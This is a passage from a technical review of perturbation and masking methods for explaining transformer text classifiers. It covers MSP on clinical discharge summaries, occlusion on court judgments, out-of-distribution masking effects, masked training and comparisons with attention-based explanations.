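MSP's running time depends on the document's length, despite the claim that it does not. The number of runs stays the same, but each run takes longer on a longer text, as the appendix notes. In BigBird the time per run grows roughly in proportion to length, so a chart of 32,768 tokens should take about eight times as long as one of 4,096. The measured times were less regular. At $P = 0.1$, MSP took 0.33 minutes for 500 tokens and 6.31 minutes for 1,000, a jump the appendix does not explain.

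Longer documents can also make the scores less accurate. While MSP measures one block, it is hiding and showing all the others at random, and their effects add noise. If the effects of the blocks simply add up, the standard error of a block's score after $N$ runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k \neq b} \beta_k^2} .$$

Suppose ten other blocks each change the probability by 0.1. The standard error is then 0.01 after 1,000 runs and 0.022 after 200. With four times as many such blocks, the error would double, and it would take four times as many runs to bring it back down. The masking rate does not appear in this formula, so $P = 0.5$ is faster only because it uses fewer runs, which makes the estimate noisier.

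#### Pairs of blocks

MSP can also score two blocks together. Each run hides a given pair with probability $P^2$, so hiding each pair about $J$ times takes $J/P^2$ runs, or 10,000 when $P = 0.1$ and $J = 100$. Stremmel and colleagues estimate that Sampling and Occlusion would take 100 million runs for a document of 1,000 tokens and 10 billion for one of 10,000.

These two figures appear to count pairs of single tokens. A 1,000-token document has only 100 ten-token blocks, which form 4,950 pairs. Using the paper's count of 100 contexts per pair and one run per context, Sampling and Occlusion would need 495,000 runs for this document and about 50 million for one of 10,000 tokens. MSP still needs far fewer, but the published comparison overstates its advantage by a factor of about 200.

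### The clinicians' review

Stremmel and colleagues used 40 discharge summaries from MIMIC's test set to check whether MSP selects useful text. They ran MSP on the first 20 and Sampling and Occlusion on the other 20, and kept each method's top five blocks for every diagnosis or procedure code that applied to a summary. Random blocks served as a baseline. Two clinicians then judged 400 pairs of a block and a code from each method, marking each block as informative or uninformative for that code. They did not know which method had produced each pair.

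| Informative blocks out of 400 | First clinician | Second clinician |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, P = 0.1 | 72 | 75 |
| Sampling and Occlusion | 41 | 45 |
| Random choice | 7 | 10 |

The clinicians agreed on 96 per cent of the blocks. MSP found about 1.7 times as many informative blocks as Sampling and Occlusion, and its advantage was larger among the highest-ranked blocks.

Some of the informative blocks would be hard to find by searching for the name of the diagnosis. For atrial fibrillation, MSP selected a block that mentions amiodarone, a drug mostly used for that condition, and hiding the block lowered the probability by 0.19. For one type of heart attack, it selected a block with the acronym "NSTEMI", and hiding that block lowered the probability by 0.42. Another block begins with "al", the end of a word that the fixed block length split.

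However, more than four fifths of MSP's blocks were uninformative. This may be partly because five blocks were required for each code, while a summary may mention a condition only once. The classifier also made many mistakes on these summaries (F1 of 0.60). If it had given a code a probability close to zero, hiding text could hardly lower that probability further, and the top five blocks would be mostly noise.

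A third possibility is that the classifier relied on text that clinicians consider irrelevant, so a block they found uninformative could still be a correct explanation. The review measured plausibility, so it cannot show whether the explanation or the classifier was at fault. Removing an equal number of blocks chosen by each method and comparing how the classifier's output changed would have tested faithfulness on the same summaries.

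The comparison is also weakened because each method explained a different set of 20 summaries, and one set may have stated its diagnoses more plainly. The reported significance tests treat the 400 judgements per method as independent, although they come from only 20 summaries, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. Running both methods on all 40 summaries would have removed most of this doubt, but would have taken about two more weeks of computing for Sampling and Occlusion.

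Stremmel and colleagues argue that BigBird's attention weights are hard to interpret, but they did not include attention among the methods reviewed, so they did not test whether the clinicians would have found the most attended blocks less informative. The review also included no explanations of very long charts. Half of the MIMIC summaries have between 1,029 and 1,929 tokens, so the evidence comes from documents much shorter than the 32,768 tokens the model was built to handle.

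According to the paper's summary, MSP finds 1.7 times as many informative blocks and runs up to 100 times faster. The first figure comes from $P = 0.1$ and the second from $P = 0.5$. At the setting the clinicians reviewed, MSP was 20 times faster.

#### Choosing the masking rate

Stremmel and colleagues chose $P = 0.1$ after a smaller review, in which one clinician judged 117 blocks for each of four rates.

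| Masking rate | Runs | Informative blocks out of 117 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 35 |
| 0.3 | 3,333 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 26 |
| 0.9 | 1,111 | 10 |
| Random choice | – | 6 |

They suggest that a low rate isolates the effect of each block better, because at a high rate most of the surrounding text is missing too. The poor result at 0.9 supports this. The evidence for preferring 0.1 to 0.5 is much weaker. They tested each rate only against random choice, and a difference as large as that between 35 and 26 would arise by chance about one time in six.

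The number of runs also differed between rates. By the formula for the standard error, the scores at 0.5 were about 2.2 times as noisy as those at 0.1. This could explain the difference even if both rates isolate blocks equally well. A fair test would use the same number of runs for every rate.

The main review used 1,000 runs at $P = 0.1$, a tenth of the number here, and the share of informative blocks was 18 per cent instead of 30. Extra noise may account for some of the gap, though the clinicians and summaries also differed.

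#### Do distant blocks interact?

In the appendix, Stremmel and colleagues used the pair scores to examine whether BigBird combines information from distant parts of a document. They looked for pairs whose joint score exceeds the sum of their separate scores and found many in 15 summaries, with a median distance of 490 tokens between the blocks. Since BigBird's local attention works on blocks of 64 tokens, they conclude that the model integrates distant information through its global and random links.

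However, the criterion detects repeated evidence but misses evidence that the model has to combine. Take the two classifiers from the pneumonia example, with $P = 0.1$, and let a pair's score be the average output with both blocks visible minus the average with both hidden. If either mention is enough, the pair scores 1 and each block scores 0.1 separately, so the pair counts as an interaction. If the classifier needs both mentions, the pair still scores 1, but the separate scores are 0.9 each, or 1.8 in total, so the pair does not count, even though only this classifier has to combine two distant pieces of text.

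A model could show the first pattern without any long-range attention. If it processed each page separately and output the highest probability from any page, two mentions on different pages would count as an interaction.

The distance of 490 tokens is also unremarkable. Two points chosen at random in a text of 1,430 tokens have a median distance of about 420, and the median would be higher for longer summaries. However, the pair analysis shows that MSP can find pairs of blocks in which one compensates when the other is masked. An auditor would want to know about such pairs before concluding that neither block matters.

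### Later use of MSP

The main later evaluation of MSP comes from an overlapping team. *XAIQA* (Stremmel, Saeedi and colleagues, 2023) used MSP to produce examples for systems that answer questions about medical records. The team trained a Longformer to assign 1,124 codes to discharge summaries, then ran MSP with whole sentences as blocks. For each code, they took the highest-scoring sentence as the answer to whether the patient had the corresponding condition.

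They compared these answers with those of ClinicalBERT and MPNet, two models that pick the sentence most similar to the code's description. Two physicians judged 200 answers from each method, again without knowing the source. The table shows how many correct answers share the key words of the description, how many match it through an abbreviation, and how many do neither. An answer can be in both of the first two groups.

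| Sentences chosen by | Shared key words | Abbreviation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 108 | 45 | 65 |
| ClinicalBERT | 128 | 12 | 30 |
| MPNet | 181 | 2 | 14 |
| Random choice | 6 | 2 | 5 |

MSP found many more answers that don't repeat the words of the diagnosis. One of them was a prescription for levothyroxine, which doctors give almost only for an underactive thyroid. MPNet found more correct answers in total, but most of them were easy.

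At least one physician accepted 173 or more of MSP's 200 sentences, a far higher proportion than in the 2022 review. But the tasks were quite different, because *XAIQA* used only the top sentence for each code, sampled from the highest scores in the whole collection, and a full sentence gives a physician more information than ten tokens. The result suggests that a very high MSP score usually points to relevant text, but that the fifth-best block for an arbitrary code is often irrelevant.

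Like the earlier study, this one tested whether the sentences were good evidence for the diagnosis, but not whether Longformer depended on them. It also did not compare MSP with attention or any other explanation method. The paper says MSP saves time over masking one block after another, but with the 2022 settings that would be true only for a summary of more than 1,000 sentences.

No independent comparison of MSP with other methods seems to have appeared by 2026. Work on similar documents has examined LIME instead. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) applied LIME to 20 discharge summaries and a model that predicts whether a hospital stay will be short or long. It found that many of the highest-scoring tokens were uninformative. LIME scores single words by default, so MSP, which scores blocks, may not share this weakness, but the 2022 review gives little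 reason to expect MSP to be free of it.

### Court judgments

Researchers have also applied occlusion to court cases, where experts can say which facts should have decided the outcome. Malik and colleagues (2021) assembled the Indian Legal Documents Corpus, a collection of about 35,000 Indian Supreme Court cases for which a model has to predict whether the court accepted or rejected the appeal. Legal experts marked passages that explained the outcome of some of the cases, and *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (2023) reports that they also ranked these passages by importance. With the ranking, researchers can check whether an explanation contains the decisive passages and whether it puts them first.

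The part with expert explanations has only 56 cases. *Vichara* (2026), a system for predicting and explaining the outcomes of Indian appeals, still uses it as a benchmark.

Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* that Malik and colleagues used occlusion to assess explanations on this corpus. Santosh and colleagues did the same for Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. Two law students and a lawyer went through 108 cases in German, French and Italian and marked passages in the statement of facts that supported or opposed the court's decision, sometimes within a single sentence.

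Santosh and colleagues took the 74 of these cases that were in the test set, deleted one to four sentences at a time, and measured the change in the model's confidence. All the sentences deleted together had the same mark (supporting, opposing or neutral), and nothing in the text indicated the deletions. The process produced about 28,000 altered copies.

Stremmel and colleagues used clinicians' judgement to evaluate an explanation method, whereas Santosh and colleagues assume that occlusion adequately measures what a model depends on and use experts' marks to evaluate the model. They compared BERT models trained on one language or several, some with extra translated data. Their main finding is that models which predict outcomes better do not necessarily depend more on the facts that lawyers consider relevant.

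Mismatches between a model and the expert annotators can have causes other than model error. The annotators read the entire case, including the court's reasoning, because a fact can support or oppose a decision depending on how the court interpreted it, while the models received only the facts. The three annotators also found the opposing passages hard to identify and disagreed about them more than about the supporting ones.

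Santosh and colleagues then tested whether the prediction depends on the name of the lower court whose decision is under appeal. They replaced that name in the statement of facts with the names of other courts. The name takes up about 7 words in a text that averages 350, yet changing it reversed the predicted outcome in some cases. Since the altered text is as complete as the original, missing text cannot explain the reversal.

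## What a masked text means to the model

Removal methods run a classifier on texts with parts missing. Because the classifier was trained on complete texts, these inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike its training data. A change in the output may therefore come from the gap itself rather than from the loss of the evidence that was removed.

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from film reviews. A classifier assigns "It's also, clearly, great fun" a positive score of 0.979. When a padding token replaces the second comma, the score falls to 0.890. Leave-one-out therefore gives the comma an importance of 0.09, though the comma expresses no opinion of the film. Neural networks tend to be less confident on unusual inputs, and Kim and colleagues argue that this makes unimportant tokens look important.

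If the gap left by masking lowered the probability by the same 0.09 every time, it would do little harm, because all scores would be too high by the same amount and their order would not change. The problem is serious when the effect depends on where the gap is, which words surround it or which label is being explained.

### A response that nobody trained

Hase and colleagues illustrate the problem with a BERT model that classifies single words from a sentiment dictionary. Replacing the word with a mask token leaves only the mask token, so every importance score is the model's output for the word minus its output for a lone mask token. The training data never contain a lone mask token, so the model's output for it depends largely on the random starting weights and training settings.

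Suppose, with invented numbers, that two copies of this classifier differ only in their random seed and give the same probabilities for every real word. Both give "positive" a probability of 0.95 for "superb" and 0.05 for "dreadful". For a lone mask, the first copy gives "positive" a probability of 0.3 and the second gives it 0.7. "Superb" then scores 0.65 and "dreadful" 0.25 in the first copy, and the scores are reversed in the second. A reader would conclude that one model relies on praise and the other on criticism, when they differ only in how they respond to the mask.

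Hooker and colleagues (2019) had earlier objected that nobody can tell whether a model does worse because information is missing or because the input is strange. Hase and colleagues reject that objection for a single trained model. Their own objection is that people expect the score to reflect what the model learned from data, while a score that depends on the random seed reflects something else. They call explanations based on such scores "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

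The single-word classifier is an extreme case, because masking the only word removes the whole text. A text with one mask among twenty real words gives the model much more information, so the size of the effect in ordinary texts has to be measured.

### Five replacement rules

Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on film review sentences (SST-2) and on SNLI, with ten random seeds for each combination. They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens and recorded how far accuracy fell. They compared five replacement rules:

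- a mask token in place of each removed token
- a closed attention mask, which stops every position from attending to the removed tokens
- a zero vector in place of the token's embedding
- deletion, which shortens the text
- words sampled from a language model, with the predictions averaged over the samples

Mask tokens and closed attention masks did best. With BERT, the better of the two beat the third-best rule by up to 1.6 points on SNLI and 2.4 on film reviews. With RoBERTa, the margins were up to 5.5 and 4.7 points. Zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens for BERT on film reviews, and sampled words were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule.

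All the rules removed tokens at random in the same proportions, so they destroyed about the same amount of evidence. Most of these differences must therefore come from what replaced the tokens. This is a strong argument against using zero vectors, a common choice in leave-one-out.

The result for sampled words is harder to interpret. A language model might complete "The film was ___" with "great" where the review had "dull". The new sentence is ordinary, and a classifier that changes its label has reacted correctly, so lower accuracy does not show that the input was strange. Hase and colleagues also used only one removal per text for this rule, because sampling was so slow. For the other four rules, they drew ten random removals and took the majority label, which recovers some of the lost evidence.

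Kim and colleagues left the mask token out of their comparison because it never appears during fine-tuning and would "obviously" be out of distribution. The accuracy figures suggest that fine-tuned classifiers still handle it better than most alternatives, presumably because it appeared in pretraining.

### Filling the hole with likely words

Kim and colleagues' remedy is to ask how the output would change if another plausible word stood in the same place. BERT estimates how likely each word $\tilde x_i$ of the vocabulary $\mathcal V$ is at position $i$, given the rest of the text $x_{-i}$. The method averages the classifier's outputs with those likelihoods as weights:

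$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{\tilde x_i \in \mathcal V} p(y \mid \tilde x_i, x_{-i})\; p(\tilde x_i \mid x_{-i}) .$$

The token's score is the difference between the log odds of the original output and those of this average. Words that annotators tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average, compared with 0.175 when a padding token replaced each word.

The full sum needs 30,522 runs of the classifier for every token. Kim and colleagues skip words with a likelihood below 0.00001, which leaves an average of 791 candidates per token and hardly changes the scores (a correlation of 0.9999). A document of 4,096 tokens would still take about 3.2 million runs, or 45 hours at 50 milliseconds each. A threshold of 0.001 leaves 33 candidates per token and cuts the time to just under two hours.

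*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) reproduced Kim and colleagues' results but found that their test favoured Kim's method. The test replaced the words an explanation scored highest with BERT's suggestions and measured how far the output fell. Pham and colleagues added leave-one-out by deletion to the comparison, and a second test that deletes the highest-scoring words instead of replacing them. The figures are areas under the output curve on film reviews, and lower is better.

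| How the test removes words | Scores from likely words | Scores from deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces them with BERT's suggestions | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |

Each method scores best on the test that alters the text the same way it does. Pham and colleagues argue that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias, so an explanation made by deletion has an advantage whenever the evaluator also deletes.

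They then used four measures without this bias, including retraining the classifier on altered texts and comparing the scores with human highlights. They found no evidence with any of these measures that replacing a word with likely alternatives works better than deleting it. One cause is the formula itself. In "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a likelihood of 0.9997, so the average is almost the original output and the word scores near zero. It still scored near zero after Pham and colleagues had randomised the classifier's last layer. In a hospital note, "atrial" before "fibrillation" would probably score near zero too. The score measures what a word adds to its context, which is worth knowing, but an auditor can't tell from it whether the classifier used the word.

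Pham and colleagues also question how much realism matters when only one word is missing. Deleting one token lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 4.9 points on their three datasets, while deleting about half of them, as LIME does on average, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Some of the larger drop comes from losing evidence, but the figures fit the view that the danger grows with the share of the text removed. Filling LIME's gaps with BERT's words brought a small, consistent improvement in the retraining tests, but no such improvement in agreement with human highlights.

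### Holes in a sparse pattern

BERT and RoBERTa use full attention. The implications of their results for Longformer and BigBird are inferred from the attention patterns, not shown by experiment.

Deleting words shifts all the later words forward. In BERT this changes their position embeddings, but every word can still attend to every other. In Longformer it also changes which words are linked. Two words 260 positions apart are outside each other's windows, and deleting ten tokens between them brings them within range. BigBird's blocks are fixed stretches of 64 positions, so the same deletion moves the first ten tokens of every later block into the block before it, where they have different window and random links. If the deleted tokens were among the first 128, ten ordinary tokens move into the global blocks and become linked to the whole document. The score for the deleted words then includes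 the effects of all these changes.

Replacing text with mask tokens leaves every position, window and block unchanged. Closing the attention mask over a passage does too, as long as the passage is short. A Longformer window reaches 256 positions to either side, so closing 256 or more consecutive positions cuts every window link across the gap, and information can cross only through a global token. In ModernBERT's local layers, closing about 64 positions would do the same. A long passage could therefore look important because the rest of the document had been communicating through its positions. Mask tokens are safer for long passages because their positions can still relay information.

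MSP uses mask tokens, and its usual masking rate of 10 per cent looks close to the rate used in pretraining. According to Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, masked language models are usually trained with 12 or 15 per cent of tokens masked. But fine-tuning for classification normally uses complete texts, and Madsen and colleagues think the model probably forgets the mask token during fine-tuning.

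MSP's masks also differ in shape from those in pretraining, because MSP hides ten tokens in a row. If pretraining masks each token independently with a probability of 15 per cent, the chance that ten given adjacent tokens are all masked is $0.15^{10}$, or about six in a billion. A model trained on scattered masks may therefore never have been trained on a gap like this. Using single tokens as blocks would be closer to pretraining, but the scores would be harder to read.

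MSP compares runs that hide a block with runs that show it, and both sets have about 10 per cent of the other blocks missing. The comparison therefore mostly cancels out any general loss of confidence on texts full of masks, but it does not cancel out changes in how the model treats the remaining words.

### Training on texts with holes

Hase and colleagues' main remedy is to train the model on texts with missing tokens. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its tokens, chosen at random. With BERT on SNLI, this raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the choice of replacement rule made almost no difference, though they didn't test sampled words because of the computation required. The clearest remaining difference, with 80 per cent of the tokens removed, was 2.2 points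 between closed attention masks and zero vectors.

Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The largest drop was 1.5 points, on a dataset about medical trial findings, and accuracy did not fall on one claim-checking dataset.

Keeping the original label may look wrong, since "The film was not dull" still counts as positive after "not" is removed. Hase and colleagues reply that a good model should learn to predict from the remaining evidence while allowing for what may be missing. This argument works better for mask tokens than for deletion, because a mask shows that a word is gone, whereas "The film was dull" looks exactly like a genuine negative review.

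Their copies always lack at least half of the text, so the model trains on these copies and the complete originals but never directly on anything in between, such as MSP's texts with 10 per cent missing. Madsen and colleagues cover the whole range by leaving half of each batch complete and masking each text in the other half at a rate drawn between 0 and 100 per cent. They then compare the model's internal vectors for a masked text with those for masked validation texts, to detect inputs that are still unusual. They report that explanation methods based on masking became consistently more faithful across 16 datasets.

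Neither procedure helps someone who has to explain a classifier that is already in use, because retraining produces a different classifier. The training also doesn't fully match how explanations are tested, since it removes random tokens while a test removes the tokens with the highest scores. Hase and colleagues estimate that training on real explanations could take up to 1,000 times as many runs. When they tried it for the last training epoch only, the models sometimes scored like ordinary ones on the standard tests, which the researchers took as a sign of weaker robustness.

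### Better scores from stranger inputs

Masked training usually makes explanations look worse. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the best comprehensiveness that a random search could find fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. On SNLI, the best sufficiency went from −1.5 to 15.4, where lower is better. (A negative value means that the model is more confident with only the selected words than with the full text.)

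Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make tests that remove words too easy to pass. A standard classifier's predicted probability swings towards 0 or 1 when many words are missing, so a few words whose removal seems decisive are easy to find. They therefore advise against preferring a standard model just because it appears easier to explain.

The same experiments compared LIME with random search, which picks sets of words at random, measures the sufficiency or comprehensiveness of each set, and keeps the best. LIME had worse sufficiency than random search in 9 of 10 comparisons, by up to 21.5 points, but better comprehensiveness in 7 of 10.

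Random search directly optimises the metric used to compare the two methods and LIME does not, so the result does not show that LIME's scores are worse than random scores. On short texts the search is also close to exhaustive. An SNLI input has about 24 tokens, and 5 per cent of that rounds up to two. There are only 276 possible pairs, and the search had 1,000 runs for each number of words to keep, while LIME had about 1,000 runs for all of them together. When Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with 250 runs per level, random search still had the better sufficiency in seven of the ten cases. LIME's ranking is therefore a poor way to find a small set of words that preserves the prediction.

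Such a set is not necessarily a good explanation. Hase and colleagues discuss an objection by De Cao and colleagues, who imagine a model that counts digits to decide whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s. Keeping a single 8 preserves the answer, so a search can return that one digit even though the model counted all the 8s and 1s. Hase and colleagues reply that the objective is at fault, not the search. That is fair, but the comparison that LIME lost used this same objective, sufficiency.

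### Correcting the outputs instead of the model

When a model cannot be retrained, one can adjust its probabilities instead. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the predictions it makes with 80 per cent confidence are right. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) measured the calibration of three image classifiers on pictures with blanked-out pixels. The calibration error tended to grow as more of the picture was missing.

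Their correction divides the scores that enter the softmax by a temperature $T$. A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even. They fit a separate $T$ for each of ten ranges of missing pixels, from 0–10 per cent up to 90–100, on only 200 images. This reduced the largest calibration error by 85 to 96 per cent, depending on the model.

Dividing by $T$ never changes which label ranks first. A classifier that returns "positive" for a blank text would still do so, but with less confidence. The correction should matter most for methods that mix lightly and heavily masked texts, such as LIME and Kernel SHAP. In MSP, nearly every run on a long document masks about the same share of the text, so a single temperature would apply throughout and the ranking of blocks would probably change little.

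Decker and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a single explanation can be from the one a calibrated model would give, but the bound is too loose to be of much use. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound on the mean squared difference is at least 4.9, but the difference between two sets of Shapley values of a probability can never exceed 4. Their experiments, which included no text, provide better support for the correction. After it was applied, explanations agreed more with where people looked and with the position of the object, though both are measures of plausibility.

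### The mask can decide the test

Holes left by masking affect how explanations are evaluated as well as how they are made. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) removed patches from breast MRI scans in the order given by each of several explanation methods and recorded the model's confidence as the patches disappeared. The table gives the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM combine the model's internal features with gradients, and gradient attention rollout adds gradients to rollout.

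| Order of removal | Black patches | White patches | Darkest value in the image | Closed attention mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no explanation method was clearly better than a random order. The black value lay outside the range of intensities in the test scans, and the patches lowered the model's confidence wherever they were placed. With closed attention masks, the same explanations did much better than a random order. An evaluator who used only black patches would have concluded that none of them worked.

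Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods changes with the mask. The evidence for this is weaker for the top two methods, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, which differ by at most 0.01 and have overlapping confidence intervals. The study also has only 116 test scans and one model, which was right 57 per cent of the time. Still, the advantage of closed attention masks agrees with what Hase and colleagues found for text.

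### Training as a condition of validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn the remedy into a requirement. They call an explanation faithful only if it meets two conditions. Under "validity", the model must have trained on the kind of altered input that the explanation uses, or training must have prepared it for such inputs in another way. Under "agreement", the scores must predict what happens when someone makes the alteration:

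$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi ,$$

where $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in the output score for $y$, $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change that the importance scores imply, and $\xi$ is a tolerance.

The proposal comes from Guide Labs, a company whose own language model meets the validity condition by design. That model is trained to restore texts with any share of their tokens masked, from none to all, so a mask is an ordinary input for it. A classifier fine-tuned on complete texts fails the condition, so its MSP scores would be invalid regardless of the number of runs.

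Requiring that a model be trained on texts with deletions or masks seems too strict for some purposes. A patient may want to know what a classifier would have returned if one sentence had been missing from the notes. Deleting the sentence produces notes that a doctor could have written, so the classifier's output on them answers the question, whether or not training included deletions. Deletion also shifts later words into other attention windows, but this is part of the answer, because the same shift would have occurred if the sentence had never been written. The requirement is more convincing for notes full of mask tokens, which no doctor would submit. The output on those notes is useful only as a substitute for the output when evidence is missing, and it can serve as one only if the model was trained on masked text.

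Meeting the validity condition does not fix an older weakness of leave-one-out. If either of two mentions of pneumonia is enough for the diagnosis, removing one leaves the prediction unchanged, so each mention scores zero. Removing both does change the prediction, so the scores fail the agreement condition, even in a model trained on every possible mask.

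## Do removal methods explain better than attention? The comparative evidence

In DeYoung and colleagues' comparison on film reviews, LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness than attention weights. LIME and comprehensiveness both work by removing words, so some of LIME's lead may come from this similarity.

Leave-one-out can be identical to the test used to evaluate it. If a comprehensiveness test removes only one token per text and uses the same replacement rule, leave-one-out always finds the token whose removal has the largest effect, and attention can at most equal it. Anyone who defines importance as the effect of removal has to accept this result, and the only remaining question is how close attention comes. Rejecting that definition requires another standard, and nobody knows the correct importance scores for a trained transformer.

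*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) is even more circular. It trains a network to produce importance scores and rewards it when the scores of the removed parts correlate with the change in the model's output. The network also learns from existing explanations, but only those that do well on ten removal-based measures of faithfulness. It then gets the best overall result on the same ten measures. This shows that a network can learn to predict the effects of removal, but it can't establish that removal is the right standard.

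Guo and colleagues also prove that one set of scores is optimal on all ten measures. The proof assumes that one set of scores correlates best with the output changes for every possible collection of removals, and repeated evidence breaks this assumption. For example, the classifier that needs either "pneumonia" or "PNA" has its output lowered by 0, 0 and 1 when we remove nothing, only "pneumonia", and both. Scores correlate perfectly with these changes only if "pneumonia" gets zero and "PNA" gets all the importance. If we remove only "PNA" instead of only "pneumonia", a perfect correlation requires the reverse, so no one set of scores is best for both collections.

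### Retraining on masked text

Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed a test of explanations for image classifiers called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The evaluator removes the part of every example in the dataset that the explanation ranks as most important, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. If the explanations found important information, the new model should do worse than one trained with random parts removed. Inputs with gaps aren't out of distribution for the new model, because its training data had them too.

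Repeated evidence is a problem here as well. If a review calls a film great and then adds that the writer really liked it, a model retrained with "great" masked can still learn the right label. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a recursive version, which masks the top 10 per cent of tokens, retrains the model, scores the remaining tokens with the new model, masks the next 10 per cent, and so on. In a test on artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried the same useful information, the recursive version removed those four first, as it should, while the original version did not.

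They summarise the result in one number. Let $p(r)$ be the model's performance when a share $r$ of the tokens is masked in order of importance, and $b(r)$ its performance when the same share is masked at random. The score is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - b(1)\big)\,dr} .$$

A score of 0 means the explanation is no better than a random choice. A score of 1 would mean that masking the first few tokens did as much damage as masking every token.

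The table gives the scores in per cent for eight datasets. The three bAbI datasets contain simple artificial stories with questions.

| Dataset | LSTM: attention | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: gradient × input | LSTM: integrated gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
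| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No measure is consistently best. On SNLI, integrated gradients is the worst measure for the LSTM but the best for RoBERTa. It also needs about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, and it often doesn't score well enough to justify that. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no general recommendation is possible and that users should test the measures on their own model and task.

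Attention does surprisingly well, with the highest score on five of the eight datasets, although on the anaemia notes the confidence interval barely excludes zero. Jain and Wallace used the same LSTM design and mostly the same datasets to argue against attention. Madsen and colleagues take the scores as evidence that attention can be faithful.

I would not go quite that far, because the test measures something slightly different.

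Masking informative words harms a retrained model whether or not the original model relied on them, so a measure can succeed by finding words useful for the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter had already shown that an LSTM's attention weights find such words. Madsen and colleagues themselves point out that retraining evaluates an architecture rather than a particular trained model.

Masking can also distort the results by leaking the true label. Importance scores are computed for that label, so "bad" may be masked in negative reviews and left in positive ones. A model retrained on the masked reviews can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can make an importance measure look less faithful than it is, but never more.

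The study also includes no occlusion method, so it can't show how attention compares with occlusion. Recursive retraining requires importance scores for every text in the dataset at every step, so Madsen and colleagues rule out SHAP because it would take too much computation. They also didn't score attention in RoBERTa, which would require choosing a way to combine many heads and layers into one number per token.

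### Disagreement among the measures

Jain and Wallace treated attention's weak correlation with gradients and leave-one-out as evidence against it. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten et al., 2021) applied the same standard to the alternatives. It compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which scores each input by how far it moves the network's activations from a reference) and two approximations of Shapley values, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. The models were an LSTM and DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. The attention scores for DistilBERT came from rollout.

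| Average Kendall's $\tau$ | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Among the other methods | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Between attention and the other methods | 0.18 | 0.16 |

These averages leave out pairs in which one method is built on the other. On DistilBERT, attention agreed with the other methods more than those methods agreed with each other. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which estimate the same Shapley values, had correlations of only 0.04 to 0.18 on that model.

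Some of this disagreement might come from LIME using only 250 samples per text. In a follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) used 1,000 samples. On IMDB, the correlation between LIME and integrated gradients rose from 0.25 to 0.65 for the LSTM, but only from 0.08 to 0.11 for DistilBERT, so the low agreement on the transformer seems to have other causes.

Neely and colleagues give three reasons why disagreement with other methods doesn't show that attention is a poor explanation. First, if the other methods also disagree with each other, the same test would rule out nearly all of them. Second, methods can mark the same word as important and still have a low correlation. For one film review sentence, almost every method marked "technically" as important, yet the average correlation was 0.01. Third, there may be more than one ideal ranking, in which case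 methods can disagree and all be faithful. Even if there is only one, at most one of the conflicting methods can be close to it, and the correlations can't be used to tell which.

This argument removes one piece of evidence against attention but adds none in its favour. Neely and colleagues suggest that people should instead judge whether explanations fit human intuition for the intended use. That would measure plausibility, and Pruthi and colleagues' surgeon experiment shows that such judgements can be badly wrong.

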